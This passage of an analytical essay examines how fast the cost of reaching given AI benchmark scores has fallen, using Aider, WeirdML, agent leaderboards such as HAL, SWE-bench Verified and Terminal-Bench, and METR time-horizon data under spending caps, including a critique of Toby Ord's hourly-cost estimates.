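The GPT-4 example suggests that even halving every two months may be too fast for older scores. In summer 2025, the author still used Llama 3.3 as the example of a cheap model that matched GPT-4. If nothing cheaper had matched GPT-4 by then, the cost of reaching its score had fallen by a factor of 430 in two years, or about 21 per year. Halving every two months would have cut the cost by a factor of about 4,000.

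### Where each series begins

The series for each accuracy level starts with the first model to reach it, which is often an expensive one. Suppose the first model costs $1 a task, a smaller version from the same company reaches the same level a month later for 10 cents, and the cost then halves every six months. After 13 months the cost has fallen 40-fold. Someone who starts counting one month later finds a fourfold fall over the next year.

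OpenAI released o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini on the same day, and the price series for 35% accuracy starts on that date. If o1-preview had come out a day earlier, the series would have opened with a huge price drop. Checking prices only once a month reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

The early drop saves customers money, but it is a poor guide to how fast the cost will fall later. It also explains part of the gap between the pooled estimate and the GPT-4 example, since several newly reached levels contribute to the pooled trend. Roodman and Bye found the same slowdown with age across many other tests.

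The price series for different accuracy levels also depend on some of the same models. When a release raises the top score from 30% to 45%, it starts the series for 35%, 40% and 45% on the same day and at the same price, and a later cheap model can lower all three at once. The 11 levels therefore provide much less evidence than 11 separate tests would, so the analysis doesn't include an error bar that treats them as independent.

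Some prices may also be misdated, because the author ran most of the models in June 2025 and assigned that month's prices to their release dates. This matters little for proprietary models, whose prices companies rarely change. Open-weight models may have cost more when they came out, in which case the analysis records their low prices too early. If Llama 3.3 already cost 0.14 cents a task in December 2024, the cost of matching GPT-4's score fell about 57-fold a year up to that point. If it reached that price only in June 2025, the cost fell about 21-fold a year. The author thought the effect on the overall trend was small, because open-weight models had little influence on the data before 2025.

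Aider also has a bias in the opposite direction. Its leaderboard lacks many small, cheap models that could probably reach the lower scores, so the cost of those scores may have fallen further than the data show.

### Aider's prices in 2025

Aider's leaderboard shows the 2025 frontier more concretely. The February rows below come from Willison (2025), *Aider Polyglot leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, and the others come from Steel.dev's *Aider*, a copy of the official top 15. The months show when each model was released, except in the first row, where February is the month by which a pairing of two models was already on the leaderboard.

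| Month in 2025 | System | Score | Full test | Per exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek R1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | $13.29 | 5.9 cents |
| February | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.9% | $36.83 | 16 cents |
| April | o4-mini (high) | 72.0% | $19.64 | 8.7 cents |
| May | Claude Opus 4 | 72.0% | $65.75 | 29 cents |
| June | o3-pro (high) | 84.9% | $146.32 | 65 cents |
| August | GPT-5 (low) | 81.3% | $10.37 | 4.6 cents |
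| August | GPT-5 (medium) | 86.7% | $17.69 | 7.9 cents |
| August | GPT-5 (high) | 88.0% | $29.08 | 13 cents |
| September | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 74.2% | $1.30 | 0.6 cents |

The last four rows dominate every other system in the table. Three of them are GPT-5 at different effort settings.

The table shows that the measured fall in cost depends on which earlier model is the baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp cost 51 times less than Claude Opus 4, released four months earlier. But Opus 4 was never on the frontier, because o4-mini already matched its score for less than a third of the cost. Compared with o4-mini, the cost fell 15-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored two points higher than both models, which is within the margin of error on 225 exercises.

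The move from o3-pro to GPT-5 is an even clearer case of an expensive first model. The cost of scoring about 85% fell eightfold in two months. It is unrealistic to expect that pace to continue, since over a year it would cut the cost by a factor of about 300,000.

Scores at a fixed budget also rose quickly. For about $13, the best score rose 17 points between February and August, from 64.0% to 81.3%. For about $37, it rose 23 points, from 64.9% to 88.0%. But these figures cover only two dates, both after reasoning models arrived, so we can't tell from them whether progress had sped up.

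Aider's official leaderboard provides little data for later dates. In June 2026, Steel.dev still listed GPT-5 in first place, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by then.

### Did scores at a fixed cost rise faster after 2024?

WeirdML's frontier snapshots suit this question better because they show the best score at each cost every six months from July 2023 to July 2025. The five snapshots give four half-year gains at each budget. Two gains come before the first reasoning models launched in September 2024, one spans the launch, and one comes after it. Because only one gain falls entirely after the launch, a single strong or weak release could make progress seem to speed up or slow down.

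At the expensive end, the record score rose in large steps a few months apart. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), by WeirdML's author, describes Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) as significant advances over GPT-4. OpenAI's o1-preview far surpassed both in September, and o3 raised the record again in April 2025. Such steps could come from either a steady trend or an accelerating one.

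Open-weight models, which are often cheap to run, took more than a year to match GPT-4, with Llama 3 405B in July 2024. DeepSeek R1 was a large advance in January 2025, and an updated version improved on it that May. Yet 11 months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had caught up with it on WeirdML. This hints that progress among cheap models sped up only briefly around the turn of 2025, but small proprietary models are also cheap and could have progressed differently.

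Results from 2026 give a rough test at a higher budget. *Agentic WeirdML* lists GPT-5.5 at 84.9% for $2.60 a task. In summer 2025 the record at any price was below 60%, so the best score for $2.60 rose by at least 25 points in about ten months, a rate of at least 30 points a year. Over the previous two years it can't have risen by more than 29 points a year, even from a starting score of zero. It started at GPT-4's score, so the actual gap between the two rates was larger.

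This is some evidence that progress at $2.60 a task sped up, though after mid-2025 rather than with the first reasoning models. The evidence is weaker because WeirdML now averages over two fewer tasks, which may have shifted the scores. The earlier rise also started low on the scale, so measuring in logits would narrow the difference.

The same test is inconclusive at slightly lower budgets. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 76.4% for $1.80, so the rise since summer 2025 is at least about 16 points, or 20 points a year. The true rise could be larger, but this minimum is below the upper limit for the earlier period.

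*Agentic WeirdML* also tested both models as coding agents that could explore the training data before submitting. In this setup, GPT-5.5 scored 88.3% for $5.30, and Opus 4.7 scored 87.9% for $9.00. GPT-5.5's cost doubled, but its score rose only about three points, partly because there was little room left below 92.3%, the average of the best scores any model had achieved on each task. The agentic runs used a different harness as well as costing more, so they don't belong in the same price series as the five-attempt runs.

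Another analysis by the same author, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, suggests that the best models improved steadily. It asked four AI models how long a typical human researcher would need to reach various scores on each task, then estimated a time horizon for each record-setting model. The horizon rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months. The analysis found no change of pace in 2024, which agrees with Epoch's finding that a single straight line best predicted WeirdML's record scores.

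The individual time estimates are doubtful because, for the three tasks the author also estimated, the AI estimates were about three to eight times as long as the author's. Adjusting for this lengthens the doubling time only to 5.7 months, so the trend is more reliable than the absolute times. But the series has only a couple of models from before spring 2024, too few to rule out slower progress earlier, and it doesn't hold cost fixed.

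WeirdML and Aider therefore do not settle whether scores rose faster after 2024 at low, middle and high budgets. WeirdML's cost chart already includes models from 2026, so extending the half-yearly snapshots past July 2025 would at least provide more than one score gain from the later period to compare with the earlier gains.

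## Leaderboards of agents that use tools

WeirdML gives a model five attempts at a task and Aider gives it two, but an agent keeps running commands and reading the results until it stops or reaches a limit. Its choices therefore largely determine the cost of a run. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, also matters more for agents, and improving it can move the frontier even if the models stay the same.

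### What an agent run costs

Long runs are expensive because the harness resends the whole transcript at every turn. Suppose the opening instructions take 5,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000 more, 500 from the model and 1,500 from a tool. The model reads 5,000 tokens on turn 1, 7,000 on turn 2 and 43,000 on turn 20. Over n turns it reads 5,000n + 1,000n(n − 1) tokens, so in long runs the total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

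The table uses prices of $3 per million tokens for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output.

| Turns | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480,000 | $1.59 | $0.41 |
| 40 | 1,760,000 | $5.58 | $1.05 |
| 80 | 6,720,000 | $20.76 | $3.06 |

Four times as many turns cost 13 times as much without caching and about seven times as much with it. Caching lowers the price of the repeated context, but the context still grows with each turn.

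SWE-rebench (2026), which tests agents on recent bug reports from open-source projects and lists the cost per problem, shows a similar saving. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $5.29 per problem in the leaderboard's August 2025 release and $0.91 in September, after the team turned on caching for Anthropic's models.

As in the games of ARC-AGI-3, failures can cost more than successes. *SWE-Effi* (2025) found that one combination of harness and model used over four times as many resources on an unsolved task as on a solved one. Suppose a success costs $1 and a failure $4. An agent that solves half of its tasks costs an average of $2.50 per task, $2 of which pays for failures. If a better model solves 80% of the tasks at the same prices, the average falls to $1.60. Better models can therefore move an agent frontier up and to the left even if token prices don't change.

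### Simple retries against elaborate agents

Early agent leaderboards reported only accuracy. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed why this was misleading. It examined three published agents, LDB, LATS and Reflexion, that were among the best on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. All three run the code they write and, when it fails, use different methods of debugging, searching or reflecting.

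The Princeton team compared them with three much simpler strategies:

- Retry: ask the same model again, up to five times, if its code fails the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the randomness of the model's answers a little each time.
- Escalation: start with a cheap model and move to a more expensive one after each failure.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than one version of LDB and cost less than half as much.

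Retrying works well on HumanEval because the benchmark comes with example tests, so a program can check whether it needs to try again, and the problems are easy enough that another try often succeeds. Planning and reflection may still help on harder work such as SWE-bench, a question the paper left open. The paper did establish that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence of a better design unless somebody has checked how accurate a simple agent would be after spending the same money on repeated tries.

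Kapoor and colleagues also used a stricter frontier than the staircase described earlier. By randomly sending some tasks to agent A and the rest to agent B, a user can get any average cost and score on the straight line between them. They therefore put an agent on the frontier only if it beats every such mixture.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Much of the same team then built a leaderboard that tracks cost by default, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They ran nine models on nine tests, in 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000. Three tests involve finding information or doing tasks online (Online Mind2Web, AssistantBench and GAIA), and three involve scientific computing (CORE-Bench Hard, ScienceAgentBench and SciCode). The others cover bug fixing (a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified), competitive programming (USACO) and airline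 customer service (TAU-bench).

The models ranged in price from Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million input tokens, to Claude Opus 4.1, at $15. The others were GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. The team replaced Opus 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web, where they estimated that Opus would cost about $20,000.

| Model | Tests on which it was on the frontier |
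|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 4 of 9 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 4 of 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high effort) | 1 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 9 |

On average, less than a third of the models were on the cost frontier, and the most expensive run was on it in only one of nine tests. Opus 4.1 did better when the team counted tokens instead of dollars, reaching the token frontier on three of eight tests, because its price held it back more than its token use did.

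Higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The paper's abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which overstates the result because the 21 include ties. The settings were modest by current standards. "High" for the Claude models meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens, so the result is weak evidence about models that reason at far greater length.

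Princeton University's *HAL*, the live version of the leaderboard, has since grown to 26,597 runs. On SciCode, o3 with tools scored 9.2% for $111, and o4-mini at low effort got the same score for $1.74 without using tools. The lesson of 2024 still held on that benchmark, although both systems scored too low to be very useful.

The mixture rule affects which models appear as optimal. Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard marks three runs as optimal: Gemini 2.0 Flash (24% for $4.72), Claude Haiku 4.5 (44% for $65) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (72% for $464). It leaves out o4-mini, which scored 54% for $259, although no other single system scored as high for the same cost or less. Sending about half the tasks to Haiku and half to Sonnet would cost the same as o4-mini and should score about 58%.

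Those costs exclude the savings from caching, so they are far higher than what a buyer would actually pay. Sonnet 4.5 comes to $9.28 a task. When the testing company Vals AI ran it on the full 500 tasks with a different harness, the model scored 70% at 81 cents a task.

The leaderboard is also a poor record of change over time. The 2025 paper priced every model at the rates of 24 September 2025, when o3 cost 80% less than at launch. The team has also stopped adding new models to focus on measuring reliability.

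### When the harness or the test moves the frontier

CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce the results of published research. Princeton University's *CORE-Agent* page lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.2% for $169 with the team's own harness, below the older Opus 4.1. With Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% for $87, and 95.5% after the team corrected grading errors by hand. Princeton University then declared the test solved. The team's harness had lowered the newer model's score, making it look as if Anthropic's models had got worse at this work. ARC Prize's standard harness similarly lowered GPT-6 Astra's score.

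A company's own harness doesn't always help. On SWE-rebench's February 2026 tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% for $1.12 per problem with the common harness, but 58.4% for $4.91 with Claude Code. SWE-rebench notes that Claude Code sometimes asks a question or waits for approval, which can end an automatic run before it has changed any code. A company's harness can also lower both cost and score. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows that Claude Code cut the cost of Opus 4.8 from $1.92 to $0.67 and its score from 88.6% to 85.8%.

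SWE-rebench keeps replacing its tasks with ones too new for most models to have seen in training. This helps it measure progress, but new tasks and new rules also change the scores of old models. In February 2026, it removed an 80-step limit, dropped worked examples from the instructions and gave agents more information about what some tests would check. With the models unchanged, Kimi K2 Thinking's score rose from 43.8% on January's tasks to 57.4% on February's, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 37.9% to 58.5%.

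Costs also changed. In September 2025, OpenAI's small open-weight gpt-oss-120b solved about 30% of problems for 3 or 4 cents each. In February 2026, the same model solved 33.3% for 19 cents. The February frontier ran from GLM-4.5 Air (38.3% for 8 cents) through Step-3.5-Flash (59.6% for 14 cents) to Opus 4.6. A comparison with the autumn frontier would reflect changes in the test as much as progress in the models.

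### SWE-bench Verified: a year on one harness

The best record of an agent frontier comes from SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks stayed fixed and nearly every model used the same harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line. SWE-bench's own team uses this harness so that differences in score reflect the models. Vals AI published 88 results by 1 September 2026, then stopped testing new models because scores were so close to the maximum.

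Grouping the results by the models' release dates gives three snapshots about five and a half months apart. The snapshots leave out the few runs that used other harnesses.

| Budget per task | End of September 2025 | Mid-March 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 60.8% (GPT-5 Mini, $0.05) | 60.8% (GPT-5 Mini, $0.05) | 93.0% (GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.04) |
| 30 cents | 69.0% (GPT-5, $0.27) | 75.0% (Gemini 3 Flash, $0.28) | 96.4% (DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, $0.10) |
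| No limit | 70.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, $0.81) | 78.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, $0.78) | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5, $1.29) |

Progress on this test sped up at all three budgets, and most at the smallest, where the gain rose from 0 points in the first period to 32 in the second. At the other two budgets, the gain rose from 6 points to 21 and from 9 to 18. In logits, the gain rose from 0 to 2.1 at the smallest budget, and from 0.3 to 2.2 and 0.5 to 2.2 at the other two.

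The cost of a fixed score also fell faster over time. A score of 69% cost 27 cents in September 2025, 17 cents in March 2026 (Kimi K2.5) and at most about a cent in September 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 88.8% for that price. The cost fell less than twofold in the first six months and at least about 17-fold in the next six. The decline normally slows as a score level ages, so age can't explain the speed-up.

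Expensive models improved first. In late May, the models that scored above 78.8% all seem to have cost more than a dollar a task: GPT-5.5 at $1.36, Opus 4.7 at $2.42 and Opus 4.8 at $1.92. Cheap models overtook them within about three months.

The frontier moved at the bottom of the price range because tokens got cheaper. GPT-5 Mini used 535,000 tokens per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash used twice as many but cost about a fifth as much per task, or roughly a cent per million tokens. Most tokens in an agent run are repeated context, so the average can be that low only if cached input costs almost nothing. Cheaper tokens do not explain the rise in scores.

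It is less clear how much of the rise reflects general ability. The tasks are public bug reports with public fixes, so later models may have trained on the answers. The results by difficulty give some reason to suspect this. Sonnet 4.5 solved 83% of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes but only 31% of those that take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the short tasks and all 42 of the long ones. A model that works out each fix for itself should still do at least slightly worse on harder tasks. But faulty tests among the short tasks could produce the same pattern, and with only 42 long tasks, some of it may be luck.

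### Terminal-Bench: steady progress, then a new test

Terminal-Bench tests agents on a wider range of command-line tasks, from training models to administering servers. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) covers 67 model configurations on one harness, up to 4 June 2026. The snapshots here are four months apart.

| Budget per task | End of September 2025 | End of January 2026 | 4 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
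| 10 cents | 29.2% (Grok 4 Fast, $0.03) | 37.1% (MiniMax-M2.1, $0.07) | 47.2% (MiniMax-M2.7, $0.07) |
| 50 cents | 37.1% (GPT-5, $0.48) | 55.1% (Gemini 3 Pro, $0.46) | 64.0% (GPT-5.3 Codex, $0.35) |
| No limit | 41.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, $0.75) | 58.4% (Claude Opus 4.5, $1.18) | 73.2% (GPT-5.5, $1.82) |

Gains rose from 8 to 10 points with a limit of 10 cents, but fell from 18 to 9 with a limit of 50 cents and from 17 to 15 without a limit. With 89 tasks, each score has a standard error of about five points, so only the slowdown at 50 cents is large enough to take seriously, and even that could be chance. Scores at the expensive end rose faster than those at the cheap end but showed no sign of speeding up. Part of the expensive end's lead came from higher spending, as the cost of achieving the record score more than doubled. The best score available for $1 or less still rose from 41.6% to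 70.0%, which Opus 4.8 achieved.

This record ends just before the summer when cheap models advanced sharply on SWE-bench, so the two tests don't contradict each other. Checking that summer on Terminal-Bench requires switching to a newer version, and the versions differ greatly. A May revision fixed 28 of the 89 tasks, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1% as a result. A mostly new and much harder set of tasks followed in July. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on the revised test and 33.8% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 75.7% to 14.3%. The gap between them therefore grew from 8.1 to 19.5 percentage points, although neither model had changed.

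Version 4.0 followed in August, dropping eight tasks, repairing others and giving agents eight hours for each task. Terminal-Bench says these changes require every model to be run again. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists release dates and the cost of a full run, so models can be compared on one version.

| Part of the frontier | End of July 2026 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | GPT-5.6 Luna, 17.3% for $300 | GPT-6 Luna, 16.4% for $100 |
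| Middle | GPT-5.6 Sol, 37.3% for $2,500 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 58.2% for $600 |
| Top | Claude Opus 5, 53.9% for $6,100 | Claude Opus 5.5, 64.8% for $4,700 |

The middle of the frontier moved most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than July's record holder at a tenth of the cost, but the best score available for $300 didn't rise. The choice of test also matters a lot. GPT-5.6 Luna came within four points of Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified but was 37 points behind it on this test.

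GPT-6.1 Sol's cost was low because it used fewer tokens. GPT-6 Sol, released a week earlier, used 5 billion tokens and cost $1,500, while the new version used 1.5 billion. Both ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, which may also have changed. Most models on this board run in their own company's harness, so it is harder than on SWE-bench to tell how much of an improvement comes from the model.

The record may have risen little since September. In late November, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* was 67.2%, from the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is 2.4 points above Opus 5.5's September score, though the two boards ran the test separately.

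Only the two Vals AI records are long enough to test for acceleration at a fixed price. The test is possible from about 5 cents to a little over $1 a task on SWE-bench Verified, across 11 months, and from about 3 cents to just under $2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, across eight months. Below those ranges there is no early frontier system to compare with, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only two dates. Because both records begin in 2025, after reasoning models had arrived, they can show whether the pace has changed within the reasoning era, but not whether progress at a given price sped up when those models arrived.

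## METR's time horizons under spending limits

The agent leaderboards with usable cost data begin in 2025, but the evaluation group METR has results for models as far back as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It reports them as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's headline figures are meant to show the best a model can do, almost regardless of cost. Two analyses of its data examine what that performance costs, with opposite results.

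### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as a way to compare AI systems with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. The model attempts each task six times.

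METR fits a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

The model has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. The exponent k controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1 and a horizon of two hours, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

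The horizon measures how long the tasks take people, and models usually work several times faster when they succeed. The curve also doesn't show how much results vary between tasks. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, which is slightly more than threefold growth a year. METR (2026) confirmed this rate in January with a larger set of tasks. Growth has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, or tenfold growth a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder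 set of tasks.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Long horizons are the least certain, because few tasks are long enough to test them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on its previous set of tasks, so the 27-hour figure depends on the new tasks.

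The same multiple of the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, it rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the fast doubling since then has been on the harder part of the scale. If anything, the change in doubling times understates how much progress has sped up.

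### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether spending was driving this trend. Over seven years, models had become about 4,000 times larger and were generating about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon by the length of that horizon in human hours. If the horizon and the cost of a task both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, METR's trend becomes what Ord calls "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible but impractical.

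METR's total spending on a model may be many times what the result required, because METR runs each model until its performance levels off, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord therefore used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 instead, which shows the time horizon each model reaches under different spending limits per task. A run that hasn't finished within the limit counts as a failure.

Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a diagonal line. Ord calls the point where a model's curve touches the cheapest such line its "sweet spot". The horizon grows faster than spending before this point and more slowly after it. He also marks a saturation point, where the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot, so spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

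At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near their limits. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate, at its full horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it fails half the time.

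GPT-5's time horizon grew less than threefold as the spending limit rose from about $10 to $240 a task. Each doubling of spending lengthened the horizon by about 24%.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both the sweet spot and saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and expected practical uses to fall further behind METR's trend.

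The evidence is weaker than it appears in the figures, partly because METR had approximated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an especially expensive model. Ord noticed that OpenAI's reasoning models looked oddly expensive and warned against relying on the comparison with human wages. He also compared hourly cost with horizon length rather than with release date. Grok 4 had the same lowest hourly cost as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about a year older. A second METR chart covers more models and counts tokens instead of dollars. In that chart, models with longer horizons still used more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest was smaller.

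### A steady 3% of human cost

A 2026 reply to Ord on the forum LessWrong uses METR's data on more models, including newer ones. It defines the cost ratio as the average cost of the AI runs that solve a task, divided by the cost of having a person do the same task. For each model, it gives the median ratio across solved tasks that were between about 0.8 and 1.3 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. This median was roughly 3% for current leading models, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. If human work costs $100 an hour, the AI costs about $3 for each hour the task would take a person.

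This contradicts Ord on hourly costs but supports him on the cost of setting records. If the ratio stays at 3% while the horizon grows tenfold a year, the cost of a task at the horizon also grows tenfold a year. At 3%, a one-hour task would cost $3 and a 27-hour task $81. Tenfold is within the range that Gundlach and colleagues found on other tests, where the cost of setting records rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

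The author attributes the rising costs to longer tasks. That explains METR's data well, but it can't explain every increase. Anthropic's Fable models, for example, became more expensive to run on the same tests during 2026.

The author also estimated how fast horizons grow when a buyer refuses to pay more than a set share of human cost. This needs two fitted curves:

chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success costs less than the cap

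The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. The author tested caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of human cost, and no cap. From 2024 onward, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months in all four cases. With an 80% chance of success instead of 50%, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. The stricter caps excluded some models, so those trends are based on fewer points.

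### Why the hourly costs differ so much

The author's main objection to Ord is that a spending limit has to cover the most expensive tasks that contribute to a horizon, and these can be much longer than the horizon. Suppose a model with a two-hour horizon solves typical two-hour tasks for $2 each and a few eight-hour tasks for $16 each. Under a $2 limit, the eight-hour successes become failures, which pulls down the fitted curve and shortens the horizon. Restoring the two-hour horizon requires a $16 limit. Ord's method then gives $8 an hour, although the two-hour tasks cost $1 an hour.

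GPT-5 shows the same effect. It solved tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only with a spending limit above $10. As the limit rose further, the horizon grew mostly because GPT-5 solved tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across the models in the reply, Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour, which is 9 to 64 times the median cost of the successes near each horizon.

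This is a sound objection to using Ord's figures as the typical price of a task. The error also varies sevenfold between models, enough to create or hide a trend. But the $59 maximum is only half the human wage in Ord's chart, so with the newer data and price estimates, even Ord's method no longer shows AI costing as much as a person. The figures of $120 and $350 an hour seem to result largely from the prices borrowed from o1.

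### Cheap successes and estimated prices

The 3% figure leaves out failed runs, which a customer also has to pay for. At the 50% horizon, there is about one failure for every success. If the two cost the same, the cost per success doubles to 6% of human cost. If a failure costs four times as much, as *SWE-Effi* found for one combination of harness and model, the cost per success rises to 15%. When the author included failures, the ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models, and it still showed no upward trend.

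Someone also has to check which runs failed. Ten minutes of checking on a two-hour task costs 8% as much as having a person do the task, which is more than the cost of running the model.

Models may also mostly solve the cheaper tasks of any given length. The tasks they fail might have cost far more to finish, so 3% probably understates the cost of a typical task. This matters less for the trend over time, because each model's ratio comes from tasks it solves about half the time, so the selection should be similarly strong for old and new models. Costs at the 80% horizon, where models fail less often, also showed no upward trend and stayed well below human cost.

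The author also found that, as a share of human pay for the same task, a model's longer successes cost no more than its shorter ones. Selection bias weakens this result more than the previous one, because a model solves only a few tasks far beyond its horizon, and those are probably unusually cheap for their length. The author acknowledges this and doesn't claim that models are more efficient on long tasks.

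The dollar figures are rough because METR's data gave only the total number of tokens in each run, without separating input from output. The author multiplied this total by the simple average of the input and output prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, which assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. Agents often read about 100 tokens for each one they write. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the simple average is $9, but a run with that 100-to-1 mix costs about $3.10 per million tokens without caching and 45 cents with full caching. If METR's totals count text again each time a model rereads it, the estimates could be 3 to 20 times too high.

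The author checked the method against a few tasks with exact recorded costs and found it reasonable, so the error may be much smaller. It would affect the trend only if it changed over time. For example, OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's own, which makes an older model look more expensive than it was and could hide a rise in the ratio. Models also ran in different harnesses, and the author couldn't find data that used the same harness for every model.

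### Budgets that grow with the task

The reply's caps are shares of human cost, so the amount a buyer may spend grows with the task. With human work at $100 an hour, the caps are:

| Task length | Human cost | Cap of 1/4 | Cap of 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $8.33 | $2.08 | $0.26 |
| 1 hour | $100 | $25 | $3.13 |
| 10 hours | $1,000 | $250 | $31.25 |

Under the strictest cap, a buyer whose affordable horizon grows from five minutes to ten hours spends 120 times as much per task. An employer who would otherwise pay a person may be happy with that, because the longer task is worth more, but somebody with $3 to spend gets no benefit from the larger budget.

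Suppose the longest horizon grows from one hour to ten in a year, with tasks at that horizon always costing $3 per hour of task length, while the cost of a one-hour task falls tenfold. By the end of the year, a one-hour task costs 30 cents and a ten-hour task costs $30. Three dollars is halfway between those costs on a logarithmic scale, so it pays for a task of about 3.2 hours. The horizon at 3% of human cost has therefore doubled every 3.6 months, while the horizon for $3 has grown only about threefold, doubling every 7.2 months.

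A simple equation gives the general result:

horizon = A × budget^e

Here A grows as models improve, and e is the sensitivity of the horizon to spending. Under a ratio cap, the budget is a fixed share of the wage times the horizon itself. Substituting this into the equation makes the horizon proportional to A^(1/(1 − e)). The size of the share changes the level of the horizon but has no effect on how fast it grows. The two doubling times are therefore related by:

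doubling time at a fixed dollar cap = doubling time at a fixed ratio ÷ (1 − e)

The equation predicts the same doubling time under every ratio cap, whatever the value of e. The close agreement between the doubling times under caps of 1/4 and 1/32 therefore can't show that horizons grow equally fast on a fixed dollar budget.

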